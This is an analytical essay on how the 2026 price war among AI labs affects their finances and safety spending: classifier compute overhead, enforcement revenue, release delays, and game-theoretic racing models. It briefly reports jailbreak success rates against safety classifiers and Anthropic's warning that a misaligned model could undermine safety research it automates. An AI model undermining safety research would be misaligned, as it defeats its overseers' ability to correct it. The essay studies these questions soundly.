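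SpaceXAI's share of Ramp businesses rose by 2.2 points in October, and so far businesses have mostly added it while keeping their existing AI suppliers. Anthropic also gained that month and OpenAI held steady. The share of businesses that paid for any AI rose by only one point, so at least half of SpaceXAI's gain must have come from businesses that already paid another AI supplier. If Ramp has started to count payments to Cursor as payments to its new owner, some of the increase may not represent new accounts.

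SpaceXAI has grown quickly before by charging a low price. In the first week of December 2025, its Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter, with about 12% of all tokens. Seven months later, only 4% of businesses on Ramp were paying the company. OpenRouter's users are mostly young companies and app developers, who like to try cheap models, and SpaceXAI's popularity with them had not yet brought it many ordinary businesses. Kharazian still thinks SpaceXAI could follow Anthropic's path, first with a strong coding product and then with a popular agent for other work.

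The market has recently become more concentrated, at least by spending. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, as more companies began to sell models. But the paper appeared in March 2026, before most of this year's changes. In Menlo Ventures' figures, the three largest labs alone contribute 2,770 points for 2025 and 4,067 for September 2026, and Anthropic's growth accounts for almost all of the increase. All the other sellers together, including SpaceXAI, had 5% of API spending.

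## What do price cuts do to labs' finances, and what does safety cost?

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. It would have been about $600 million higher without "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" (amended prospectus, quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That figure is right only if customers would have bought just as much at the old prices, so the cuts probably reduced revenue by less.

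The $600 million is 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been. This is small relative to the price cuts because most of them came late in the quarter. Fable 5.1's cheaper cache reads applied to 30 of the 92 days, and Opus 5.5's lower rates to only nine. The longest-lasting cut was probably on Sonnet 5, whose introductory price stayed in place all quarter instead of rising to $3 and $15 in September, as The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* describes. All three cuts will apply throughout the fourth quarter, and the November cut to Fable will reduce revenue further. If Anthropic's average price fell by 20% for a whole quarter, roughly what Ramp measured across its customers in October, the company would lose about $3.5 billion at the third quarter's volume.

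### Why did Anthropic make an operating loss?

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company mainly blames $5.0 billion of computing used under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The company does not name price cuts as a main cause, but they were large enough to turn a very small profit into the reported loss. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps use constant.

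| Third quarter of 2026 | Operating result |
|---|---|
| As reported | −$0.57 billion |
| Without the price reductions and discounts | +$0.03 billion |
| Without the donation charges | +$1.43 billion |
| With short-term computing a third cheaper | +$1.10 billion |

The last row is only an illustration, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much extra it pays for short-term computing. The $5.0 billion is the full cost of that computing, much of which Anthropic would also have paid under a long-term contract. If short-term computing costs 14% more than long-term computing, the extra is about $600 million, the same as the effect of the price cuts. Anthropic says short-term computing costs "significantly more", so short-term contracts probably hurt its finances more than the price cuts did.

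Price cuts matter more for the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donations. It fell from 19% to 15%. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, puts the adjusted profit at $2.5 billion. Adding $600 million to both profit and revenue raises the margin to about 18%, reversing most of the fall. Anthropic attributes the fall largely to short-term computing. Price cuts and computing can both explain it if Anthropic's other costs grew more slowly than its revenue.

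The two effects are also connected. Anthropic orders long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it planned most of this autumn's supply in 2025, before the price war. When lower prices bring in more work than it planned for, it has to rent extra capacity at short notice. Cheap tokens therefore add to its short-term rental bill, although Anthropic also rents this way for its own research.

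Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. The share was 55% in the first half of the year. These figures cover research and training as well as serving customers, so they are compatible with the high gross margin that Anthropic reportedly described to a partner. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from notes that investors can convert into shares, which Anthropic has to record as a bigger liability when its value rises. The loss therefore has little to do with prices or computing.

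### What has Anthropic promised to spend?

Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due between October 2026 and September 2027, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Of the total, $213.8 billion either depends on conditions, such as a partner raising money or finishing a building, or carries a right to terminate.

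Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the first year's commitments. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic can cover a gap for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it needs much higher revenue before the decade ends, and if prices halve, it has to sell twice as many tokens to get the same revenue. The new capacity should let it sell that many, probably at a lower cost per token. It also means Anthropic would lose a great deal if growth stopped for any reason, including a long safety delay.

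### How do OpenAI and Google compare?

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to investor documents obtained by *The Wall Street Journal* and reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). It lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. The loss figures exclude $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. On a similar basis, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

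OpenAI has not published an equivalent of the $600 million figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of its loss comes from price cuts. Price cuts can't explain most of it. Even if OpenAI had charged twice as much for everything and kept every customer, the extra $10 billion in revenue would not quite have covered the loss. Some evidence suggests that its strategy of selling cheaply is working. Its president, Greg Brockman, said business sales doubled in the quarter and now make up more than half of revenue, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for its newer models and business products. OpenAI also has advertising income, which Anthropic lacks. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that ChatGPT began showing ads in February and that by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a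 year, but that amount would cover about eight days of third-quarter losses.

Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Its parent, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion of revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising, and more than $100 billion of profit. A loss as large as OpenAI's would use up less than half of Alphabet's average quarterly profit that year. Alphabet doesn't report Gemini's profit or loss separately, so outsiders can't tell whether Google sells Gemini below cost, but it could do so for years.

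Google could also delay a model for safety reasons at less risk to the company, because a bad quarter for Gemini would hardly affect its ability to pay its bills. It may still choose not to delay. OpenAI depends on new money from investors, so it is most at risk from a delay that makes growth look weak.

### How could the stock market affect safety spending?

Investors have recently become more cautious about Anthropic and OpenAI. 吕 relays market reports that some existing and potential investors were considering valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in early November, down from an earlier expectation of about $2 trillion. OpenAI reportedly lowered the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The reported reasons were falling technology shares, more expensive financing and doubts about how soon spending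 on computing will pay off.

At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would be worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect fast growth, so news that lowers their expectations can reduce the company's market value by far more than the business itself loses. A 1% fall would be $15 billion. A listed company also has to publish results every quarter, and delaying a model's release from September to October moves its sales into the next quarter's report.

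Impatient shareholders have limited power over Anthropic. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Shareholders therefore can't force the company to cut its safety teams, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay employees in stock, which would affect the founders regardless of their votes.

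In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay real costs for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company. This is a judgement about how Anthropic presents itself to investors, not evidence of what it spends. Anthropic does warn investors about extreme risks, however. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. An investor who took this warning seriously would want more safety testing.

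### What do labs spend on safety?

No frontier lab publishes a full safety budget, and no system yet exists for regular, audited reports of how labs divide their computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs regularly report how much goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the numbers.

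The closest available figure to a cost for safety is Anthropic's estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, when safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research used about 12%. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also describes its plan to have independent evaluators inside the company verify such figures.

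It is possible to turn the 6% into a rough sum of money. Suppose Anthropic's gross margin is 75%, as The Information reported, that serving costs are all computing, and that the July share held for the whole quarter. Then

serving customers: 25% × $16.96 billion = $4.2 billion

research and training: $9.9 billion − $4.2 billion = $5.6 billion (after rounding)

safety work: 6% × $5.6 billion = $340 million

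That is 2% of revenue and just over half the effect of the price cuts. The safety figure would be higher if customers used less of the computing than this, but it could not exceed about $590 million even if all the computing went to research.

Tests before release must cost less than this, because "safety work" presumably includes research unrelated to any particular launch. What counts as safety work is also debatable. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could count that training as work on safety or on capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) regard the line as too blurred for a perfect classification, and they would count doubtful cases as work on capabilities. A lab that wants to look careful has an incentive to count them as safety work.

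Staff probably cost less than computing. If a lab had 500 people working on safety at $1 million a year each (both numbers are invented), it would spend $125 million a quarter, or 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue. Even with the money, a lab can't always hire quickly, because the specialists it needs are scarce.

Outside testers cost labs very little money. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, and METR has a policy against taking payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Outside testing mainly takes up engineers' time and days before the launch.

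OpenAI once promised much more than 6%. In July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20%.

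OpenAI did not keep its promise, which covered a fifth of the computing it had secured by mid-2023, a small amount by the standards of 2026. The promised computing was also for research, not for testing models before release. Still, the episode is the clearest public case of a lab announcing a safety budget, and the team apparently lost out to other uses of the chips. A dollar budget would not have protected the team, because chips were in short supply.

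### How much do filters add to each request?

The best measurements of what filters cost to run come from Anthropic's papers on its constitutional classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller models that check users' requests and Claude's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted subjects, such as ordinary chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as chemical weapons.

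Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the first version of the safeguards Anthropic considered practical to run added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. With it, the share of automated attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues described a design that needs much less computation. A simple check called a probe uses calculations the model has already made while processing the text, so it adds almost no computation. A larger classifier examines the exchange only if the probe flags it as suspicious. This cut the computation used for filtering by a factor of 40 compared with running a full classifier on every exchange, and Anthropic put the remaining overhead at about 1%. The system refused 0.05% of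 ordinary requests.

The difference matters a lot when prices fall. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens to serve, and the lab cuts its price from $4 to $3.

| Filter overhead | Gross margin at $4 | Gross margin at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| 23.7% | 38% | 17.5% |

The older filter costs 47 cents per million tokens whether the lab charges $4 or $3. That is about a quarter of the lab's gross profit at $4 and almost half at $3. A price war therefore gives a lab more reason to remove or weaken an expensive filter, and also more reason to invent a cheap one. On estimated serving costs of $4.2 billion a quarter, a 23.7% overhead would add about $1 billion, while a 1% overhead would add $42 million.

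Anthropic doesn't run the same filters on every model, so neither sum is an estimate of what it spends. The 1% also covers only one kind of misuse protection, not everything done to live traffic. Some outsiders assume that filters use much more computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a sample disclosure in which classifiers use 4% of a lab's computing and serving customers uses 19%. These numbers are made up to show what a disclosure would look like, but their ratio is close to that of Anthropic's older filter.

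Filtering is hardest to afford on the cheapest models. If a classifier costs a lab two cents per million tokens, that is 0.25% of the $8 price for input on Fable 5.2, but 20% of the 10 cents OpenAI charges for input on GPT-6 Luna. A weaker model may need less filtering because it can do less harm, but small models are improving quickly, and last year's frontier abilities are now available at Luna's prices. Probes help too, because they cost less to run on smaller models.

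Some safeguards reduce sales even though they use little computing. Anthropic retains Fable users' data to detect abuse, and Mowshowitz lists this among the company's difficulties in the third quarter. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with cheaper cache reads, adjusted safety interventions and new privacy safeguards for business users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that this combination could become the pattern for future launches. Customers evidently complain about safeguards as well as prices, and a lab can respond to both in one release.

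### What does it cost to turn customers away?

Customers that Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth but did not say how much of this revenue it expects to lose.

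If these customers provided the same share of revenue in the third quarter, cutting all of them off would have cost the lab $850 million to $1.2 billion in revenue that quarter. That is more than the price cuts cost it and well above the estimate for safety computing. Enforcement may be a lab's most expensive safety measure, even though the lost revenue would never appear in a safety budget.

The real cost would probably be lower. Some customers would probably change their behaviour to keep their accounts. Others may have broken commercial terms that have little to do with danger, so safety enforcement may put less revenue at stake than the full 5% to 7%. And when a lab is short of chips, it can cut off one customer and sell that capacity to another. Anthropic was renting computing at a premium that quarter, so serving fewer rule-breakers would also have reduced its spending on its most expensive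 computing. Once new data centres open and chips are no longer scarce, a lab that turns away a paying customer loses the full profit on the sale.

Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The numbers don't show whether it is equally strict with its biggest customers. Most of the banned accounts presumably paid little or nothing, and banning a million free accounts is an easier decision than ending one contract worth $10 million a year.

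### What would a three-week delay cost?

Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so three weeks of revenue is $3.9 billion. A delay costs far less than that because customers go on using the previous model. What the lab loses is the extra revenue the new model would have brought:

lost revenue = weeks of delay × weekly revenue × extra share from the new model

| Extra revenue from the new model | Lost revenue in three weeks | Lost gross profit at a 75% margin |
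|---|---|---|
| 5% | $194 million | $145 million |
| 10% | $387 million | $290 million |
| 20% | $774 million | $580 million |

Fable 5's first month gives some idea of which row is realistic. The model received 11.4% of what businesses on Ramp spent with Anthropic, but some of that money would otherwise have gone to cheaper Claude models. An extra 5% to 10% in revenue therefore seems reasonable for a new top model in its first weeks. A three-week delay would then cost Anthropic roughly $200 million to $400 million, and OpenAI about $115 million to $230 million under the same assumptions.

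The estimate assumes that revenue catches up once the model is out. If customers who provide 1% of revenue instead left for a year because of the delay, Anthropic would lose another $680 million, so the revenue it never recovers could easily exceed the revenue that is only delayed. The evidence on switching suggests that most customers wait. OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra's October release after the model fell short in safety tests, and OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp was flat that month, though having other new models to sell must have helped.

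Delaying a release also costs more when the new model is cheaper to run. Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5, so a three-week delay would have meant renting extra chips at a premium for three more weeks. But a lab that already sells all its capacity can't earn much more from a better model unless it raises the price or serves more customers with the same chips.

### Is money, computing or time the scarcest?

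Money is the least scarce of the three for Anthropic and Google. Anthropic could double its estimated spending on safety computing for about $340 million a quarter, which is small compared with its $146.6 billion of available funds. OpenAI has less money to spare, but a similar sum would add only about 3% to its quarterly loss. If these labs test too little, a lack of cash probably isn't the reason.

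Computing is harder to find. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A shortage of chips probably limits long-term safety research more than it limits testing before a release, because those tests need a lot of computing only briefly, and a lab can rent it at a premium if it really wants to.

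Time is the scarcest resource for testing before a release. By these estimates, a three-week delay costs Anthropic about as much as all the computing it uses for safety in a quarter, and renting more computing capacity can't let an outside evaluator fit three weeks of study into one week. Beyond that cost, a delay also risks losing customers or disappointing investors. Competition therefore gives labs an incentive mainly to release sooner, and a lab can keep increasing its safety budget while giving its testers fewer days.

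AI may soon make this worse. Anthropic told investors that its models may "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which 吕 explains as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year. If new models arrive twice as often, a three-week test takes up twice the share of each model's time on sale. Claude can take over some of the testing, and it already does a growing share of Anthropic's safety research. But Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine that research, and Deutscher reports that the company is considering human review of some research tasks its models now perform automatically. These reviews would take up some of the time that automation saved.

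## In theory, does competition lead labs to test less?

A lab that delays a model's release by three weeks for more tests bears the cost of the delay, but many of the people those tests protect are not its customers. Researchers have modelled this choice since at least 2013. In most of their theoretical models, competing labs take less care, or move faster, than they would if they could agree on a common standard. But nearly all of these models describe a race to be first, which is a different kind of competition from a price war.

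### Two labs choose whether to rush

Suppose two labs have equally good new models, and each can either test fully or rush the release. The table shows each lab's profit from sales, in invented units, before subtracting the cost of any accident.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 10 each | A gets 5, B gets 14 |
| Lab A rushes | A gets 14, B gets 5 | 10 each |

A lab that rushes alone reaches customers first and takes some from its rival. If both rush, they split the market as before. Rushing adds a 5% chance of an accident. An accident costs the lab L in repairs, damages and lost business, and costs outsiders 400.

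If L is 20, the expected cost to the lab is 5% of 20, or 1. When its rival tests, a lab earns 13 by rushing and 10 by testing. When its rival rushes, it earns 9 by rushing and 5 by testing. Each lab earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 9, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A more expensive accident changes the result:

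testing is the best reply to a lab that tests if 10 ≥ 14 − 0.05L, so L ≥ 80

testing is the best reply to a lab that rushes if 5 ≥ 10 − 0.05L, so L ≥ 100

When L is above 100, both labs test. Between 80 and 100, each lab wants to do whatever the other does, so they could end up with both testing or neither testing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes that the race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma, warns against putting much weight on the numbers in such tables beyond their order. That applies here too, but the order itself changes with L. The same two labs can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma or have no conflict, depending on how much they would lose in an accident.

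### Who pays for an accident?

When both labs rush, the expected loss to outsiders is 40, because each lab has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 400. With L at 20, each lab is only 1 worse off than if both had tested. The labs therefore have some reason to want a truce, but much less than outsiders do.

Outsiders would have this problem even without competition. If customers were so eager for the new models that each lab could make 12 in sales when both rushed, each would earn 11 after the expected cost of an accident. A single company that owned both labs would then rush both models, and outsiders could still expect to lose 40.

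Economists call a loss like this one, which falls on people outside the sale, an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats harm to third parties as a market failure and adds that a company may lose customers to less cautious rivals if it delays a release for more testing. These two problems make each other worse. In the example, competition pushes labs to rush, and they do so because they bear so little of the harm.

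Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that customers, liability and regulation give AI companies reasons to make safe products, but that these incentives are probably weaker than in other industries. (All three worked at OpenAI at the time.) Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. A disaster could also cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, and the company has no financial reason to consider losses beyond that amount.

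A lab can have good reason to test without bearing all the harm. If it had to pay for a fifth of the outsiders' loss, or 80, L would rise from 20 to 100 and full testing would be a best reply to either choice by its rival. Making it pay for all the harm could delay release too long, because customers also lose when a useful model arrives late. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a lab with no rivals releases at the right time for society when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. If customers gain twice as much from a model as the lab earns, the lab gets a third of the benefits and should bear a third of the harm.

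### Would labs test if they trusted each other?

Trust matters when L is between 80 and 100. Take L = 90, and let p be the probability, in one lab's judgement, that the other will test. The expected profits are:

testing: 10p + 5(1 − p)

rushing: 9.5p + 5.5(1 − p)

Testing is better if p is more than a half. Askell and colleagues use this kind of calculation to identify what helps companies cooperate: more confidence that the other company will cooperate, a bigger reward when both do, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from taking advantage of the other, and a worse result when neither cooperates. When L is 20, trust alone can't make testing the better choice, because a lab earns more by rushing even if it is certain its rival will test.

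Labs also compete again at the next release, so each can test until the other rushes once, then rush every later release in return. With L still at 20, a lab that rushes first gains 3 now and loses 1 on each later release. If it values each release at a fraction d of the one before, those losses add up to d ÷ (1 − d), which cancels the gain when d is three-quarters and exceeds it when d is higher. The leading labs release new models about every ten weeks, and it is hard to believe they discount the next one by more than a quarter. Askell and colleagues likewise expect repeated problems of this kind to be easier to solve than single ones.

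But this only works if each lab can see what the other did. A system card lists the tests a lab ran, but a rival can't easily tell from it whether the experts had enough time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how much it matters whether firms can see each other's actions. In their model, two firms keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's future profits by 3%. If the chance of disaster that month is below 3%, the firm continues regardless of what its rival does. If the chance is higher, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

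If each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, they can end up racing until disaster comes. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh begin with a real example from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

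People also behave roughly this way in a laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but each player who chose it accumulated risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe play, as did a taste for risk. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment shows the effect of competitive pressure only when no outsiders can be harmed. A company with lawyers and a board may also react differently.

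### Do more rivals, or closer ones, make it worse?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much teams mind losing. It runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

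Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By giving up a little safety, a team raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1 ÷ n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole range of skill.

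| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong's model, more teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because the two models involve different information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable they or their rivals are, and can infer from this that the race is close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn that a rival has stopped, which makes it safe for them to stop too. By that logic, publishing benchmark scores could speed up a race, while publishing how long the tests took could slow it down.

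This model assumes that one winner takes everything, so it is a poor guide to the market for business customers, where a lead can last less than two weeks and companies that fall behind keep selling. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race with no finish line, in which companies still have a reason to hurry if they are close together.

Newer models of the race also limit firms' resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether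 or not they took part.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario with three labs. When they race, they take 18 months to get from models that automate machine-learning engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all of them, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. In this model, time for safety research therefore matters much more than computing, and restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all.

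The 18 months and the 75% come from an outside scenario and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the racing labs would choose the assumed speed, so the finding that the contest explains most of the hurry depends heavily on the assumed speed. The model still shows clearly how the pressure works. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

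### How much does a lab gain by being first?

The model by Choi and colleagues comes closest to the choice a lab faces before a release. Two firms each have a new model that may be unsafe. Each can release it now or test it for one period first. If only one firm releases early and its model proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that lead. A safe model earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs the firm 9.5, and the chance of this is 10%. Releasing now therefore brings an expected loss in the first period:

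0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9.5 = −0.05

If tests reveal every fault, the two firms together do best by waiting to release their models. But a firm that releases first gains a larger market share later if both models are safe. This example assumes an 85.5% chance that both are safe, which allows for some similarity between the models, and does not discount later profits.

| First firm's later share | Gain from going first | Result |
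|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.086 | Both release at once |
| 55% | 0.043 | Both release at once, or both test |
| 52% | 0.017 | Both test |

In the middle row, a firm rushes only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and both firms would be better off if both waited.

Competition can also make firms wait too long to release. If tests reveal little and the two firms' models probably share the same faults, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from what happens. This doesn't seem to describe the frontier labs of November 2026, which released their top models within nine days of each other.

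The size of the first-mover advantage is disputed. Choi and colleagues expect a lasting one, because early users supply data that improves the model, good models help to build their successors, and customers find it costly to switch. An essay in Lawfare argues that the advantage won't last, because rivals quickly copy what a leader has learned and AI products have few network effects, meaning that they don't become much more useful as more people use them. Askell and colleagues accept that late arrivals often do better than pioneers, and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases.

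Most business customers seem willing to wait a few weeks, so the evidence from them mostly favours Lawfare's side for delays of that length. A lab might still rush if its managers believe customers won't wait.

### Does a price war have the same effect?

A lab can cut its prices without testing less. Askell and colleagues use price wars as an example of a collective action problem that mostly does good: the sellers would all prefer higher prices, and customers benefit because the sellers can't agree on them. Rushing a release is different because the harm falls on outsiders. The main model of Choi and colleagues leaves out price competition, and in Gan's model the labs' payoffs don't depend on serving customers, so neither is much help in understanding the price cuts of 2026.

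In the game between two labs, a price war can lead both labs to test more. If it halves all the profits from sales, each lab gets 5 when both test or both rush, and a lab that rushes alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 2.5. Once L reaches 40, testing is the best reply to a rival that tests, and once L reaches 50, it is also the best reply to a rival that rushes. If L is 60, both labs rush before the price war and test after it. The price war makes customers less valuable, so a lab gains less by winning them early, while the accident costs as much as before.

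But L may not stay the same, because it includes the profit from customers who would leave after an accident, and a price war reduces that profit too. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) considers products whose quality buyers can't check before they pay, and assumes that no court enforces the seller's promises. If a seller cheats, all buyers find out and never trust it again. The seller keeps up its quality only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than what it gains by cheating once. When competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good quality, the seller has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for better quality. A price above that cost gives the seller a reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages partly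 because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

Allowing for the possibility that customers never find out, a lab keeps testing if

chance of discovery × yearly profit at risk ÷ interest rate > saving from cutting tests

Suppose a lab could save $50 million by cutting its tests. It makes a profit of $20 million a year from customers who would leave if they found out, and at an interest rate of 10% that income is worth $200 million. If the chance of discovery is 40%, the lab can expect to lose $80 million by cutting its tests, so it keeps testing. Then a price war halves the profit. The expected loss falls to $40 million, but the saving is still $50 million because specialists' salaries haven't changed, so the lab cuts its tests.

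These two examples point in opposite directions because each leaves something out. Let m be the profit per customer, a the number of extra customers a lab wins by rushing, and v the number it would lose after an accident. Let q be the added chance of an accident, D the damages and repairs, and s the saving on tests. Then

gain from rushing = a × m + s − q × (D + v × m)

A price war lowers m. If a is larger than q × v, the lab wins more customers by rushing than it can expect to lose through accidents, so a lower m makes rushing less attractive. If a is smaller than q × v, a lower m makes rushing more attractive. For a delay of a few weeks, a and q × v are probably both small, and theory alone doesn't show which is larger.

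A lab that is losing money, as OpenAI is, can still have a lot to lose from an accident during a price war, because the accident would mainly threaten the profit its investors expect later. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers experience bad quality themselves, which is the larger weakness in applying their theory to AI labs. A company notices if a model gives its customers wrong answers, but it may never learn that the same model helped a stranger make a pathogen, and if it does, it may keep using the model anyway.

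Price wars can also make customers quicker to switch. If a lab that rushes alone gets 17 and leaves its rival with 2, the thresholds rise from 80 and 100 to 140 and 160. If profits also halve, the thresholds are only 70 and 80, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Customers who switch easily also leave a lab sooner after an accident, which raises L.

Lower profits leave less money for tests, though this affects OpenAI much more than Anthropic or Google. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, bigger budgets always speed up development, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, more resources can make a market with few firms safer because each can then afford both speed and safety. A price war that shrinks the budgets of a few large labs could therefore make the market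 less safe.

In practice, price and release speed are partly linked, because many price cuts come with new models. A lab that wants to match a rival's price may have to release its next model sooner, which can leave its testers less time.

### When can competition support testing?

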